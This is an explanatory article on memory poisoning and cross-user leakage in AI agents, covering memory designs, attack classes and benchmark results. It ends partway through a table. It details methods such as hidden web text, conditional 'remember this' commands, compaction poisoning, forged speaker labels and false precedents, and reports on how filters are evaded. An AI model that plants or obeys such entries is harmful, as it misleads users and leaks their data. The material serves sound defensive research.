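# Memory poisoning in AI agents: how it works, what has happened, and whether leakage between users is the most common failure

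## What does an AI agent remember, and for whom?

Memory poisoning is an attack in which an adversary gets text into an AI agent's stored notes, and that text changes what the agent does in a later session. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps and can use tools such as search, email or code. The model computes each reply from the text in its input (its context window) and keeps none of that text after the session ends. If a developer wants the agent to use a customer's preferences next week, they have to save those preferences outside the model and load them back into its input.

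Attackers target that store, but an agent that serves many people can also mix up their information and leak it from one user or organisation to another without any attack. Whether such leakage is the most common failure of agent memory depends on what agents store, who can read it, and which incidents count as leakage.

### Kinds of memory

Persistent memory is anything an agent stores in one session and can load in a later one. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) lists several forms: vector databases, knowledge bases, validated facts, past reports and records of how earlier tasks went. Lin, Hao and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) that a larger context window improves recall within a session, but its contents do not pass automatically to the next session or to another user.

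The most familiar kind of memory is the saved user fact, such as a name, a diet or a preferred programming language. Google's Gemini assistant can store such facts in its long-term memory. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of an attacker whose planted text rewrites facts in that memory, so that Gemini still gives wrong answers weeks later.

Other agents keep summaries of past sessions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical cooking assistant whose memory holds its standing instructions, the user's preferences and summaries of earlier conversations. A user who mentioned a dietary restriction last month doesn't need to mention it again. But summaries can change what the user said. In PASB, a test that Lin and colleagues describe, a user makes a claim in one session and the researchers test the agent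 in a new one. The claim sometimes appeared in the stored notes with more confidence than the user had expressed.

A third kind, the vector store, represents each entry as a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. When a query q arrives, the system computes its embedding φ(q), retrieves the k entries whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to it (those that point in the most similar direction), and gives them to the model along with the query. *SMSR* (2026) names LangGraph, AutoGen and MemGPT, three systems for building agents, as examples of this design. The similarity score measures only meaning, so it doesn't take into account who wrote an entry, or for whom, unless a developer adds a separate filter.

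An agent doesn't have to search for instruction files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads memory files when it starts, and their contents apply to everything that follows. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from the software security community OWASP, counts such files as part of the agent's trusted operating environment, along with hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) and local configuration. Until version 2.1.50, Claude Code placed user memories in the system prompt, the standing instructions to which a model gives particular weight.

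Some agents store their own past solutions. EHRAgent, a research system, writes code to answer questions about hospital databases. It saves each solved case as a record containing the question, the background knowledge it used and the code it wrote. When a similar question comes in, the old record serves as a worked example. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies EHRAgent with one memory bank shared by all its users. It also studies MURMUR, a framework for agents in group settings, run on data from a Slack workspace. There the shared memory is the whole conversation, so the agent sees what every team member has written.

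These kinds of memory overlap in practice, since one vector store may well hold user facts, summaries and old solutions. For leakage, it matters more who else reads from the same store. A personal assistant normally uses saved facts for one account only, while all users share EHRAgent's memory bank and the Slack history.

### Write, read, act

Yang and colleagues describe any such agent with three operations. The first runs after each interaction and updates the store:

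S(t+1) = W(S(t), u, x, y, a)

Here S(t) is everything in the store at step t, u is the user who made the request, x is the request, y is the agent's reply, and a is any actions the agent took, such as running a database query or sending a message. W is the memory write, the rule that turns these into the new state S(t+1). A simple W appends the whole exchange, while a more selective one extracts a fact or writes a summary.

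At some later step t′ a user u′ sends a request x′. This may be the same user or a different one. Two more operations follow:

z = R(S(t′), u′, x′)

(y′, a′) = f(u′, x′, z)

The memory read R selects a view z from the store, such as the five most similar entries or the full team transcript. The agent function f, which is the language model and the code around it, then uses the request and z to produce the new reply y′ and the new actions a′.

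An example from the same paper shows the cycle going wrong. User A asks a hospital agent to count last year's patients. The agent takes "last year" to mean the calendar year and correctly answers 0. User B asks the same thing but specifies the past 12 months, and gets 2, which is correct for that question. W saves the exchange, including B's gloss on "last year". User C now asks A's original question. R finds B's exchange, because it is about exactly this subject, and puts the gloss into z. The agent answers 2, and C has no reason to suspect anything. (Yang and colleagues went on to measure how often this sort of thing happens under controlled conditions.)

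The user appears in all three equations, which can mislead, because W doesn't have to record who was speaking and R doesn't have to select by who is asking. If W drops u, R can't filter by user later. Even if W keeps u, it has no effect on what R retrieves when R searches by similarity alone.

Siu and colleagues write the acting step slightly differently, as a ~ f(· | p, Tr, M), where the model samples its next action a given the user's prompt p, the record Tr of what it has done and observed so far in this task, and the memory M. The model receives all three as input. *SMSR* summarizes the consequence as "data IS instructions", because a retrieved memory works as an example for the model to follow even when it contains no command. User B, for example, never told the agent how to treat anybody else's questions.

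Other surveys divide the cycle into more phases. Lin and colleagues use six: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, forget and roll back. Storing, which includes compressing and merging entries, fits inside W, and executing corresponds to f. The three equations have no separate term for sharing between agents or for deletion. Deletion is hard because a summary can remain after the entry it came from is gone.

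### Principals, provenance and authority

A principal is a person, organisation or other party that an agent acts for, and whose data and instructions the agent must keep separate from those of others. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state*, guidance for companies that build agents on Amazon's cloud, uses the word this way when it asks developers to limit each principal to the namespaces (labelled compartments of memory) that its task requires.

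Siu and colleagues draw the permissions as a graph, where an arrow from a user to a calendar means that the user may access it. User A has an arrow to A's calendar but not to B's. Databases and operating systems have controlled access this way for decades. But an AI agent is also a node in the graph, with arrows of its own. An assistant that serves both people can reach both calendars, so whether A learns about B's appointments depends on what the assistant does after reading them.

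Provenance is a record of who or what a stored item came from, and under what authority. For the cooking assistant, the logged-in user and the pantry database are authenticated sources and a recipe blog is not. Suppose the memory contains the line "prefers imported olive oil". This is a preference if the user told the assistant so, but it may be an advertisement if the assistant picked it up from a blog. Because the wording is the same, only provenance can distinguish the two. Lin and colleagues ask for a record that traces each entry back through every summary and merger to the original write, because a source label alone tends to get lost at those steps.

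Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input without the authority to give them. It is indirect when the agent reads the instructions in a page, email or document, and direct when the attacker types them to the agent. Siu and colleagues object to earlier work that counts any instruction found in data as an attack, since a user may legitimately ask an agent to follow the steps in a document. Their example is a request to delete a file, which can be routine cleanup or sabotage even when the wording is the same. Whether an instruction was authorized matters even more for memory, where the instruction may surface long after anyone can recall who gave it.

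In memory poisoning, an adversary supplies content that enters an agent's persistent memory and changes its later behaviour. The content often enters through prompt injection, and *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) traces how untrusted input gets written to memory. But prompt injection does not always poison memory, since an injected instruction to forward an email does its damage within the session and may leave nothing stored. Poisoning also does not require an injected instruction, because the poisoned entry can simply be a false statement.

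### Two older kinds of poisoning

Before agents had memories, "poisoning" referred to attacks that work differently, such as corrupting the examples from which a model learns. An attacker who poisons training data has to reach it before training ends, and the effect is stored in the model's weights, so every copy of the model carries it. Memory poisoning happens while the product is running and doesn't change the weights. According to Sotiropoulos, companies increasingly adapt an agent by adding to its memory instead of fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrow set of examples), which moves the dangers of fine-tuning out of controlled training pipelines and into live deployments.

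Memory poisoning is also related to the poisoning of a fixed document collection. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which looks up relevant passages in a collection, such as a company's policy manuals, and gives them to the model with the question. An attacker has to get a document past whoever curates that collection, but agent memory usually has no curator. *SMSR* observes that the agent itself writes to memory continuously, typically adding at least one entry per interaction. An attacker can therefore try to plant entries through the same process that stores useful context.

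Lin and colleagues compare attacks that require progressively less access. AgentPoison assumes an attacker who can write directly to the collection the agent retrieves from. MINJA needs only ordinary queries, which any user of a shared agent can send. In eTAMP, the attacker never contacts the agent and controls only a web page that the agent visits.

The standard industry category, Memory and Context Poisoning, covers several of these. It is the sixth entry (ASI06) in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released in December 2025 after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors and a review by experts from bodies including the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Sotiropoulos, a co-lead of the list, presented the entry in January 2026 as an attack in which adversaries "poison RAG stores, memory, or context windows"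 to plant false knowledge, bias the agent's logic, or trigger hidden or risky behaviour across sessions or agents. His overview slide, still marked as a release candidate, uses the name "Memory & Context Injection", while Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* prints the same sentence under the "Poisoning" name.

So ASI06 is broader than memory poisoning in the strict sense. It includes document collections, and also context windows, which disappear when the session ends, although the entry's co-lead emphasizes persistence when explaining it on OWASP's site. The category is narrow in another respect, because its definition starts with adversaries, and nobody in the story of the miscounted patients was one.

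### Leakage, with and without an attacker

Cross-principal leakage occurs when information stored for one principal reaches another principal's session without authorisation. Lin and colleagues state the rule that a leak-free read would have to satisfy:

R(q, π, M) ⊆ { m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m) }

When a principal π makes any query q, the read operation may return only entries m from memory M whose scope, the list of principals entitled to them, includes π. This rule applies to whole entries. According to the same survey, a summary blended from several people's entries needs a separate check because there may be no single entry left to test.

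Leakage takes two forms. In disclosure, the agent shows one principal's data to another. In contamination, one principal's stored content changes the results another receives, even if the second principal never sees that content. Because of contamination, authorisation has to cover use as well as reading. Everyone on the hospital team might be entitled to read User B's exchange, which would satisfy the formula above, but nobody had decided that the agent should apply B's meaning of "last year" to C's count.

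Either form can occur with an attacker or without one, which gives four cases.

| | Disclosure | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | A customer keeps rephrasing questions to a shop's support agent until a reply contains another customer's order history. | Someone plants a false record in the chat history of a shared financial agent, and the agent uses it when serving another user. |
| **No attacker** | A colleague asks a laboratory's agent what the group is working on, and the answer gives away another researcher's unpublished plans. | An analyst defines "last year" as the past 12 months, and the agent applies that definition to a colleague's question. |

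Researchers have described each of these cases. ADAM, an attack that Lin and colleagues review, automates the persistent customer's questioning. It uses the replies so far to estimate what else the private memory is likely to contain, then adapts its next question. The financial agent is ElizaOS, which handles cryptocurrency. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) describes how researchers used injected text to poison its shared conversation history, which the agent then retrieved automatically when interacting with different users.

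*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a laboratory scenario in which an agent learns one scientist's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and writes them into a "playbook" for the whole group. The agent is working as designed when it does this. It saves whatever improves its performance, and it cannot tell what is safe to share from what is sensitive to a particular user.

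The upper right cell contains the cases that are both poisoning and leakage, where an attacker's entry reaches someone else through a shared store. Much poisoning never reaches a second user. If a malicious web page plants a false fact in the memory of one person's assistant and harms only that person, the case falls outside the table because no second principal is involved. Leakage also often occurs without poisoning. The persistent customer adds nothing false to the support agent's memory, and the cases in the bottom row involve no adversary.

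Security surveys tend to sort these cases by which security property fails. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey about robots and other physical agents, treats memory poisoning as a violation of integrity, meaning that the stored content can no longer be trusted, and memory leakage as a violation of confidentiality. This division works for the upper-right cell and the two disclosure cells. It fits the miscounted patients badly, because no secret got out and every entry in the store was true for the person who wrote it. Lin and colleagues cover such cases by also counting it as an integrity violation when an authorised process distorts what it stores, such as when a summariser turns a tentative remark into an apparent fact.

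Which failure is "most common" therefore depends on which cells of the table one counts. A privacy officer who tallies exposed records counts the left-hand column. A security team that logs attacks counts the top row, plus the single-user poisonings that the table leaves out. Someone auditing wrong answers would count the right-hand column and might find most of the errors at the bottom, where nobody reported them because they looked like ordinary results. Leakage could rank first in one of these tallies and much lower in another, even though all of them draw on the same events.

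Sorting incidents by OWASP's categories would not remove the difficulty. OWASP's separate list for language-model applications has entries for Sensitive Information Disclosure and for Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and a leak from a pooled vector store could go under either. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a security vendor's glossary page, instead uses ASI06 for "cross-tenant vector bleed", in which one customer organisation's data surfaces in another's searches. That is the vendor's reading, and it fits poorly with a definition that begins with adversaries. Across both lists, the most likely entry for the hospital analyst's wrong count is Misinformation, which covers false but credible output and would not mark the error as a memory failure.

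## How does hostile text enter an agent's memory and act later?

Suppose a small company uses an AI agent for purchasing. An employee asks it to compare prices for cardboard boxes, and the agent opens several web pages. One of them contains a false statement that Firm X is the certified box supplier for businesses in the region. Six weeks later, the employee asks for help with a trade fair, and the agent recommends shipping the samples in boxes from Firm X. The statement has to pass through five steps to affect that recommendation, and at each one the software omits a check that might have stopped it.

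The agent first fetches the page. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a similar attack, which the security company Forcepoint demonstrated on a travel assistant. A program extracted all the text from a web page, including text hidden from human visitors, and passed it to the model without the layout. Such a setup doesn't check whether a person could have seen the text, and the model can't tell from the plain text it receives.

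Next, the agent decides what to save. It has standing instructions to remember useful facts, and a supplier's certification is useful to a purchasing agent. Nobody has told it to check whether the statement is true, or whether the owner of a web page should be allowed to add to the company's supplier information.

When the agent saves the fact, it shortens it to something like "certified supplier for boxes: Firm X", dropping the web address and any "according to". Nothing checks whether the note sounds more reliable than the page was.

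The note then sits unused until the trade fair. The employee's request mentions shipping samples, so a search that matches text by meaning finds the note about boxes. The search doesn't check where the note came from.

Finally, the agent acts on the note. The model receives it in the same format as the company's real preferences and recommends Firm X, as Forcepoint's assistant later recommended a fake travel provider. The agent has no rule that a note from a web page is too weak a basis for a purchase. The employee can't make that judgement either, because the page has been out of view for six weeks.

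### Four write channels

Companies can build the saving step in several ways, and the attacker's task depends on which they choose. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a June 2026 study by Dash and colleagues at Huawei Canada and the University of Waterloo, sorts them into four write channels. The attacker in the study is an outsider who can plant text in web pages, emails, documents or tool outputs, but can't read the agent's memory, doesn't know which model it runs on and can't pose as the user. Dash and colleagues exclude agents whose users share one memory store, so their results don't show how often poisoned text spreads from one user to another.

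They distinguish the channels by what starts a write and what decides its content. In an explicit write, an instruction does both. The agent reads "remember this" and stores what follows without further judgement. Developers intend this instruction to come from users, but a web page can also contain it.

In a memory write prompted by the system's policy, the agent follows a general rule that the developer put in the system prompt, such as to keep relevant information. Any text the agent reads can trigger the write, and the model decides whether the text fits the rule. The statement about Firm X entered memory this way.

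Compaction starts when a conversation nears the context window's limit or when a session ends. A model summarises the conversation, and the summary replaces the original. Some agents use the summary only to continue the same session, while others also save it to persistent memory. The summary's content depends on both the compaction prompt and what the model treats as important.

In the fourth channel, the agent finishes a task and saves the steps it took as a skill, a set of instructions that it can load for similar tasks. It may do this after completing a new kind of workflow, recovering from an error or being corrected by the user. A poisoned skill is more dangerous than a poisoned fact because the agent carries out the skill's steps directly.

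### Nine weaknesses and six attacks

Dash and colleagues then list nine structural vulnerabilities that make these channels exploitable. Two are in the language model. It processes everything as one sequence of tokens (the units of text it works with), with no firm boundary between instructions and data. It also can't reliably identify which source a passage came from when its input contains text from several sources.

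Two more weaknesses are in the system prompt. Memory policies tend to be vague. OpenClaw's, for example, says to save relevant or important information, and a planted claim can easily sound relevant. Compaction prompts usually don't ask the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources, so the model summarises both together.

The remaining five come from the architecture around the model:

- Nothing validates an entry between the decision to save it and the save itself.
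- User messages, web pages, tool outputs and old memories all share one context.
- Outsiders can influence when compaction happens, since a long document helps to fill the window while the planted text is still in it.
- Nothing inspects a new skill before the agent stores it.
- Some agents refine their skills through use. They treat every step that ran without an error as validated, so later revisions may come to depend on a planted step.

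This list helps identify who could fix each weakness, but it doesn't rank them. The study tests attacks that exploit several weaknesses at once and never removes one to measure its contribution.

Firm X could use any of six classes of attack. One is explicit command insertion, where the firm writes an instruction on the page for the agent to remember it. Another is conditional command insertion, where the instruction is to save the claim once the user says something like "yes" or "ok", which most users soon do. A third is salience-driven compaction poisoning, where the page repeats the claim in different words so that the summariser treats it as important.

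The other three classes contain no command and no suspicious repetition. Policy-conformant fact injection states the claim as an ordinary fact. False precedent insertion supplies a made-up record of a successful earlier order, in the format the agent uses for its own experience. Skill-procedure insertion includes an order from Firm X in a task that the agent will then save as a skill. Dash and colleagues call these weak-signal attacks because the text looks like legitimate content.

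### What MPBench measured

To test the attacks, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. The cases cover seven areas of work, including email, calendars, web browsing and running code. The researchers ran it on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both with default settings and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Of the two, only HERMES can create skills.

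Each attack case has two sessions. In the first, the agent does a task whose materials include the planted text, and a separate language model then judges whether the agent's memory contains the entry the attacker intended. In the second, the agent receives a new request on a related subject, and the judge decides whether its response follows the planted entry. The second measurement uses only the cases in which the write succeeded. When an attack fails at this stage, the measurement doesn't distinguish between an agent that never found the entry and one that found it and ignored it.

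The table gives both rates in per cent. The "both" columns multiply them to show how often an attack succeeded from start to finish.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: written | Then followed | Both | HERMES: written | Then followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3 | 44.2 | 8.1 | 42.7 | 86.3 | 36.8 |
| Conditional command | 67.9 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 76.0 | 92.8 | 70.5 |
| Salience-driven compaction | 45.1 | 11.3 | 5.1 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 59.5 |
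| Policy-conformant fact | 8.3 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 64.5 | 42.1 | 27.2 |
| False precedent | 31.7 | 11.7 | 3.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 | 26.0 |
| Skill procedure | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.3 | 61.7 | 36.0 |
| Average | 34.3 | 17.4 | 5.3 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 42.7 |

Attacks on HERMES succeeded on average about eight times as often as attacks on OpenClaw, though both agents ran the same model. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save, and its memory reaches the compaction threshold after only 2,200 characters. It also copies its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a poisoned entry is in the model's context whether or not it is needed. OpenClaw checks its memory only when the model calls a search tool. The HERMES features that help an attacker also help the agent on long tasks.

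A false claim stated as plain fact, which is how Firm X entered memory, was saved less often than any other attack on OpenClaw. On HERMES, the agent saved it in almost two thirds of cases. Whether a false claim on a web page is a serious threat therefore depends heavily on how the developer has set up the memory.

These figures come from only one model, and Dash and colleagues generated the cases with another. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers put the planted text in a block labelled as untrusted, so the agent had a warning that deployed agents may lack. On the other hand, they worded the later request so that it would bring up the poisoned entry, which real users have no reason to do. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 310 cases, instead gives the agent a natural later task that doesn't mention memory or restate the planted content.

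### Do prompt-injection defences carry over?

A company's existing prompt-injection filters may miss many planted entries. Dash and colleagues tested four filters as sold or published: PIGuard, DataFilter, CommandSans and PromptArmor. They caught between 23% and 68% of the attacks. PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as its guard, did best and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless cases. DataFilter did worst on both counts, catching 23% of the attacks and flagging 53% of the harmless cases.

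The filters mostly missed the attacks that contained no command. PromptArmor detected 84% of strong-signal attacks but only 43% of weak-signal ones, and PIGuard's detection rate fell from 52% to 18%.

Retraining or adapting three of the filters for memory poisoning produced mixed results. PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks rose to 47%, but its overall rate reached only 48%, and it raised more false alarms. PromptArmor got slightly worse. Dash and colleagues conclude that detection did not meaningfully improve, which slightly understates the change in CommandSans. Its detection rate rose from 52% to 61%, and its false alarms fell from 45% to 9%. But even the best adapted filter missed more than a third of the attacks.

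A filter can also let an attack in even when it correctly judges each entry harmless on its own. *MemPoison* (2026) describes entries that are plausible individually and do damage only when the agent retrieves them together or when a later situation triggers them. A filter that checks entries as they are written must either admit these entries or block many useful memories that look the same.

### How stored text gains authority

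A visitor who reads about Firm X on an unfamiliar website can treat the claim with suspicion, but the agent later encounters it as a line in its own notes. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen. In its example, a web page contains an instruction to resume a certain workflow whenever the agent sets up monitoring. The agent's memory writer records this as the *user's* workflow, which gives the agent reason to think the user said so, though the user never did. By then, the note may contain no words that sound like an injected command, so a filter would have nothing to detect.

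Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how often this happens. They built 350 pairs of conversations from customer-service records. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim. In one, the user states it; in the other, it comes only from a tool, a document or the assistant, and the user never adopts it. They then had seven language models write memories from these conversations. Each model did this under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory systems such as Mem0 and Letta.

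In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some claims gained authority that their source didn't have. The other combination saved none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the models left out 74% of the unauthorised claims, stored 18% with too much authority and stored 8% with their proper status. About two thirds of the unauthorised claims that entered memory had therefore gained authority.

Zhan and colleagues also tested what agents do with such notes. They gave seven models a stored claim without its source, followed by a task that needed it. The models took the action in 50.3% of cases where the claim was unauthorised and 49.4% of cases where the user had stated it. The notes were identical, so the models had no way to distinguish the two. Writing the source into the note in ordinary language reduced the rate of unauthorised actions only to 40.5%.

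The source of a piece of text can get lost in the software that prepares a conversation for summarising or in the model that summarises it. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, examined this software in nine open-source coding agents. Five convert the whole conversation into one plain string before summarising it and mark each speaker with a label in the text, which someone who controls a file or web page can imitate. The other four keep the speaker in a separate field that page content can't alter.

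Summaries in the first group recorded the same planted approval as the user's own instruction in 87% to 100% of runs, depending on the agent. Agents with a separate field never made this mistake, though their summaries often kept the planted line and attributed it to a document. There were only 15 runs per agent, and Dabirsiaghi works for the security company Pixee, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The result also qualifies the claim by Dash and colleagues that poor source attribution is a weakness of models, because in the first group's five agents, ordinary code had discarded the source of the text before the model saw it.

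Software that keeps the speakers separate isn't enough by itself, however. Every turn in the conversations that Zhan and colleagues used had a role label, but the models still dropped the source when they wrote their notes.

Even an accurate summary can be attributed to the wrong speaker. When Claude Code compacts a conversation, it puts the summary where a user message would go, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex does the same when it compacts locally. Fei, Fei and colleagues observed this in all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in the two products (*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, 2026). The position matters because some security tools treat the text there as evidence of what the user wants. Progent, for example, derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request and blocks all others.

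Fei and colleagues had Progent write new permissions for each request, and gave the agent a task in which the user had already said which account to pay. An attacker's notice mentioned a different account as plain data. Progent never permitted a payment to the attacker's account when it worked from the user's own words, but permitted one in 91% of cases when it worked from a summary by a leading model. The rate was 59% when a different model wrote the permissions. The models that wrote the summaries often flagged injected instructions as suspicious but rarely flagged false data.

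### Why false data is hard to spot

Fei and colleagues prove that this is partly a limit on any system that sees text without knowing who wrote it. Take a record that contains an important detail, such as an account number. Let p_L be the probability that the system accepts the detail when a legitimate source wrote the record, and p_A the probability when an attacker wrote it. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

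P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of the text the system reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart they are, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they never overlap.

The system's decision depends only on the text t, so some function g(t), with values between 0 and 1, gives the chance of acceptance. p_L is the average of g over legitimate texts, and p_A is its average over the attacker's texts. By the definition of total variation distance, these two averages can't differ by more than TV.

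If an attacker perfectly copies the format and typical values of genuine records, and nothing else in the text depends on who wrote it, the total variation distance (TV) between forged and genuine records is 0. Any system that reads only the text will then accept forged records as often as genuine ones, even with a better prompt or a larger model. Injected commands are easier to catch because legitimate invoices and supplier listings seldom address the AI agent reading them.

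Real forgeries are rarely perfect, so filters can catch some of them. PromptArmor caught 43% of the weak-signal attacks in MPBench. But the statement about Firm X could match a genuine trade listing word for word, and then only knowing where it came from would help to identify it as forged.

### The success chain

For the attack to work, the agent has to write the statement to memory, read it again in a later task and act on it. The probability of success is the product of three terms:

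P(success) = P(write) × P(read given write) × P(act given read)

The last term assumes that the entry has been written and read. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) define success the same way in *Hidden in Memory*, as the product of three indicators for injection, retrieval and use. Each is 1 if that stage succeeds and 0 if it fails, so a single failure makes the product 0. They state that storing a false memory is necessary but not sufficient for success.

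As an illustration, with numbers that come from no experiment, suppose that an agent stores a planted claim 95% of the time, retrieves a stored claim in 40% of the relevant later tasks and acts on 70% of the claims it retrieves:

0.95 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.27

The attack succeeds in about 27% of those tasks, even though the agent stored the claim almost every time. Storing it every time would raise success only to 28%, while doubling the read rate to 80% would raise it to 53%. Pulipaka and colleagues show that attackers can increase the read rate by rewording the false memory so that its meaning is closer to the requests a user is likely to make. The formula covers one later task, but an entry that stays in memory can affect others.

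Multiplying the three rates is reliable only if they all describe the same cases. Pulipaka and colleagues measured the stages separately, partly because Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored just 15 of the planted memories about agent actions, too few to show much about what happens after storage. If the claims an agent is most likely to store are also the ones it is most likely to ignore, multiplying the separate averages will overstate the danger.

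Zhan and colleagues avoided this problem by following the same 350 unauthorised claims through an end-to-end test. The agent wrote 139 of them (40%) to memory and took the prohibited action in 59 of those cases, which is 42% of the claims written to memory and 17% of all the claims.

### Why a high write rate proves little

The write rate, which is the share of planted claims an agent stores, is the highest possible success rate in any one later task. An agent that stores 95% of planted claims might act on nearly all of them or on none.

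*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems on the same agent. One test filled each memory with about 48 ordinary conversations before planting a single piece of hostile text. Graphiti stored at least part of the text in every run, but it influenced only 1.5% of later tasks. Letta stored it in 96% of runs, and it influenced none. Mem0 stored it least often of the five systems, in 48% of runs, yet it influenced 2.6% of later tasks, the highest rate of these three. Ranking the three by how often they stored the text would therefore have wrongly made Mem0 look safest.

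The explanation is that text written to memory may not reach the model later. Graphiti keeps whole episodes but answers searches with short facts about relationships. In one run that the researchers inspected in a separate test, it had stored the hostile text exactly, but the search results omitted it. In Letta, the earlier conversations seem to have kept the new text out of the part of memory that the model always sees.

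An attack that affects only a small share of tasks can still have a fair number of victims. The 1.5% for Graphiti was spread over many later tasks, and at least one task went wrong in 13% of runs. The 1.5% is more relevant to the risk in the next task, and the 13% to the risk over the whole time an entry stays in memory.

The write rates from different studies aren't directly comparable either, because the studies define a successful write differently. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues count a write as successful if even a fragment of the planted text's meaning survives. Pulipaka and colleagues require the stored memory to match the attacker's intended meaning, and Zhan and colleagues require the complete claim. A summary that kept the name of Firm X but lost the recommendation could be a success in *MemoryDojo* and a failure in the other two.

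The rate at which an agent acts on hostile text can also change when the write rate barely does. When Dabirsiaghi gave a coding agent a summary of a short conversation, it ran the attacker's command in 5 of 5 trials. With conversations of 112,000 tokens or more, it did so in 2 of 5, although the false approval had entered the summary every time. At 263,000 tokens, the agent also obeyed a genuine approval from the user in only 2 of 5 trials, so it hadn't detected the forgery. These samples are tiny, but *MemoryDojo* has a larger example, in which the hostile text's influence increased. After the researchers used a language model to improve the wording of the text, Letta stored it in 96% of runs instead of 99%, but the share of later tasks that it influenced rose from 15% to 46%.

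## How often do memory attacks succeed in experiments?

In published experiments, memory attacks succeed anywhere from 0% to over 90% of the time. The success rate depends a lot on how much access the attacker has. It can also change a lot with researchers' choices, such as how much they put in the memory beforehand and how closely the user's later request matches the planted text.

### From editing the store to asking questions

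*Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) points out that AgentPoison (2024) requires direct write access to the agent's memory, while MINJA doesn't. Because the attacker can always write the entries, AgentPoison's success depends only on whether the agent retrieves them and acts on them. The attack shows what a poisoned memory can do once it is in place, but an outsider would usually have to break into a company's database to edit it.

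In MINJA, from 2025, the attacker is an ordinary user who sends queries to an agent with shared memory. Suppose they want a hospital's agent to return patient B's data whenever a doctor asks about patient A. They ask routine questions about A and add a remark that A's records are now under B's number. The agent works the remark into its answer and saves the exchange as a solved case. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the remark each time, so that the saved cases look more like normal ones. When a doctor later asks about A without any such remark, the agent may retrieve these cases, follow their example and return B's data.

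Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) cite MINJA's reported results in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. The attacker got the malicious record into memory in over 95% of attempts, and the full attack succeeded in over 70% of attempts on most datasets. Because the doctor and the attacker are different users, each successful attack is also leakage between users, specifically contamination.

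### What six ordinary records changed

Sunil and colleagues object that these rates come from idealised conditions, in which the memory held little or nothing before the attack. An agent in a working hospital would have accumulated many legitimate cases. To see how much this matters, they rebuilt the attack on an agent that answers questions about health records.

The experiment began with an empty memory, and the attacker sent two queries. The agent could retrieve up to three entries for the doctor's question, but the memory contained only the attacker's entries. The agent used the wrong patient's data in 62% of attempts with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B.

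The researchers then put six legitimate records in the memory before the attack, four about general health queries and two about patient A. The attack's success rate fell to 7% with GPT-4o-mini and to 0% with Llama. Doubling the number of attack queries to four made no significant difference.

Much of the fall comes from how this agent searches its memory. It ranks entries by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another. A doctor's question contains only patient A's number, as do the two legitimate records about A. The attacker's entries also contain B's number and the remark about the move, so they are less similar to the question and tend to drop out of the top three results. With Llama, the agent accepted the attacker's queries almost every time but never used the wrong patient's data, probably because the correct examples in memory gave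 the model a pattern to follow.

This experiment was small, covering only one pair of patients and one question. Sunil and colleagues describe 50 variants of the attack, but their exact figure for GPT-4o-mini, 6.67%, can't be a share of 50 attempts. It would fit 1 in 15, so some of the tests were probably smaller than planned. A fall from 62% to 7% is still hard to attribute to chance. The experiment can't show whether a full memory protects an agent or whether the protection comes from having correct records on the same subject. The search mechanism suggests that most of the protection came from the two records about patient A.

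### One document

In most of the 2026 experiments, the attacker leaves text where the agent will read it and never talks to the agent. In eTAMP, text from a web page enters the agent's record of its current task, and the agent may consult that record in a later task.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested attacks in which a document that a user gives to an assistant is meant to make it save a false memory about the user, for instance that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain server. They call this sleeper memory poisoning because nothing happens until a later conversation makes the memory relevant. They combined false memories with documents from 15 sources, including news articles, patents and computer code, to make 700 cases. In 500 of these, the memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs or the assistant's manner, and in 200 it concerned actions the assistant should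 take. They had a language model propose and revise candidate wordings for the attack, and used one wording for all the documents.

They compared two ways of saving memories. In one, the model selects what to save and calls a memory tool, as in ChatGPT. In the other, a separate program such as Mem0 reads the conversation afterwards and selects what to save. For the later session, they mixed the false memories with harmless ones and had another model pick the relevant ones. The table gives the rates in per cent for the memories about actions. The last two columns cover later requests on a related subject.

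| Model | Stored by the model | Stored by a separate program | Retrieved, if stored | Acted on, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 | 98 | 83 |
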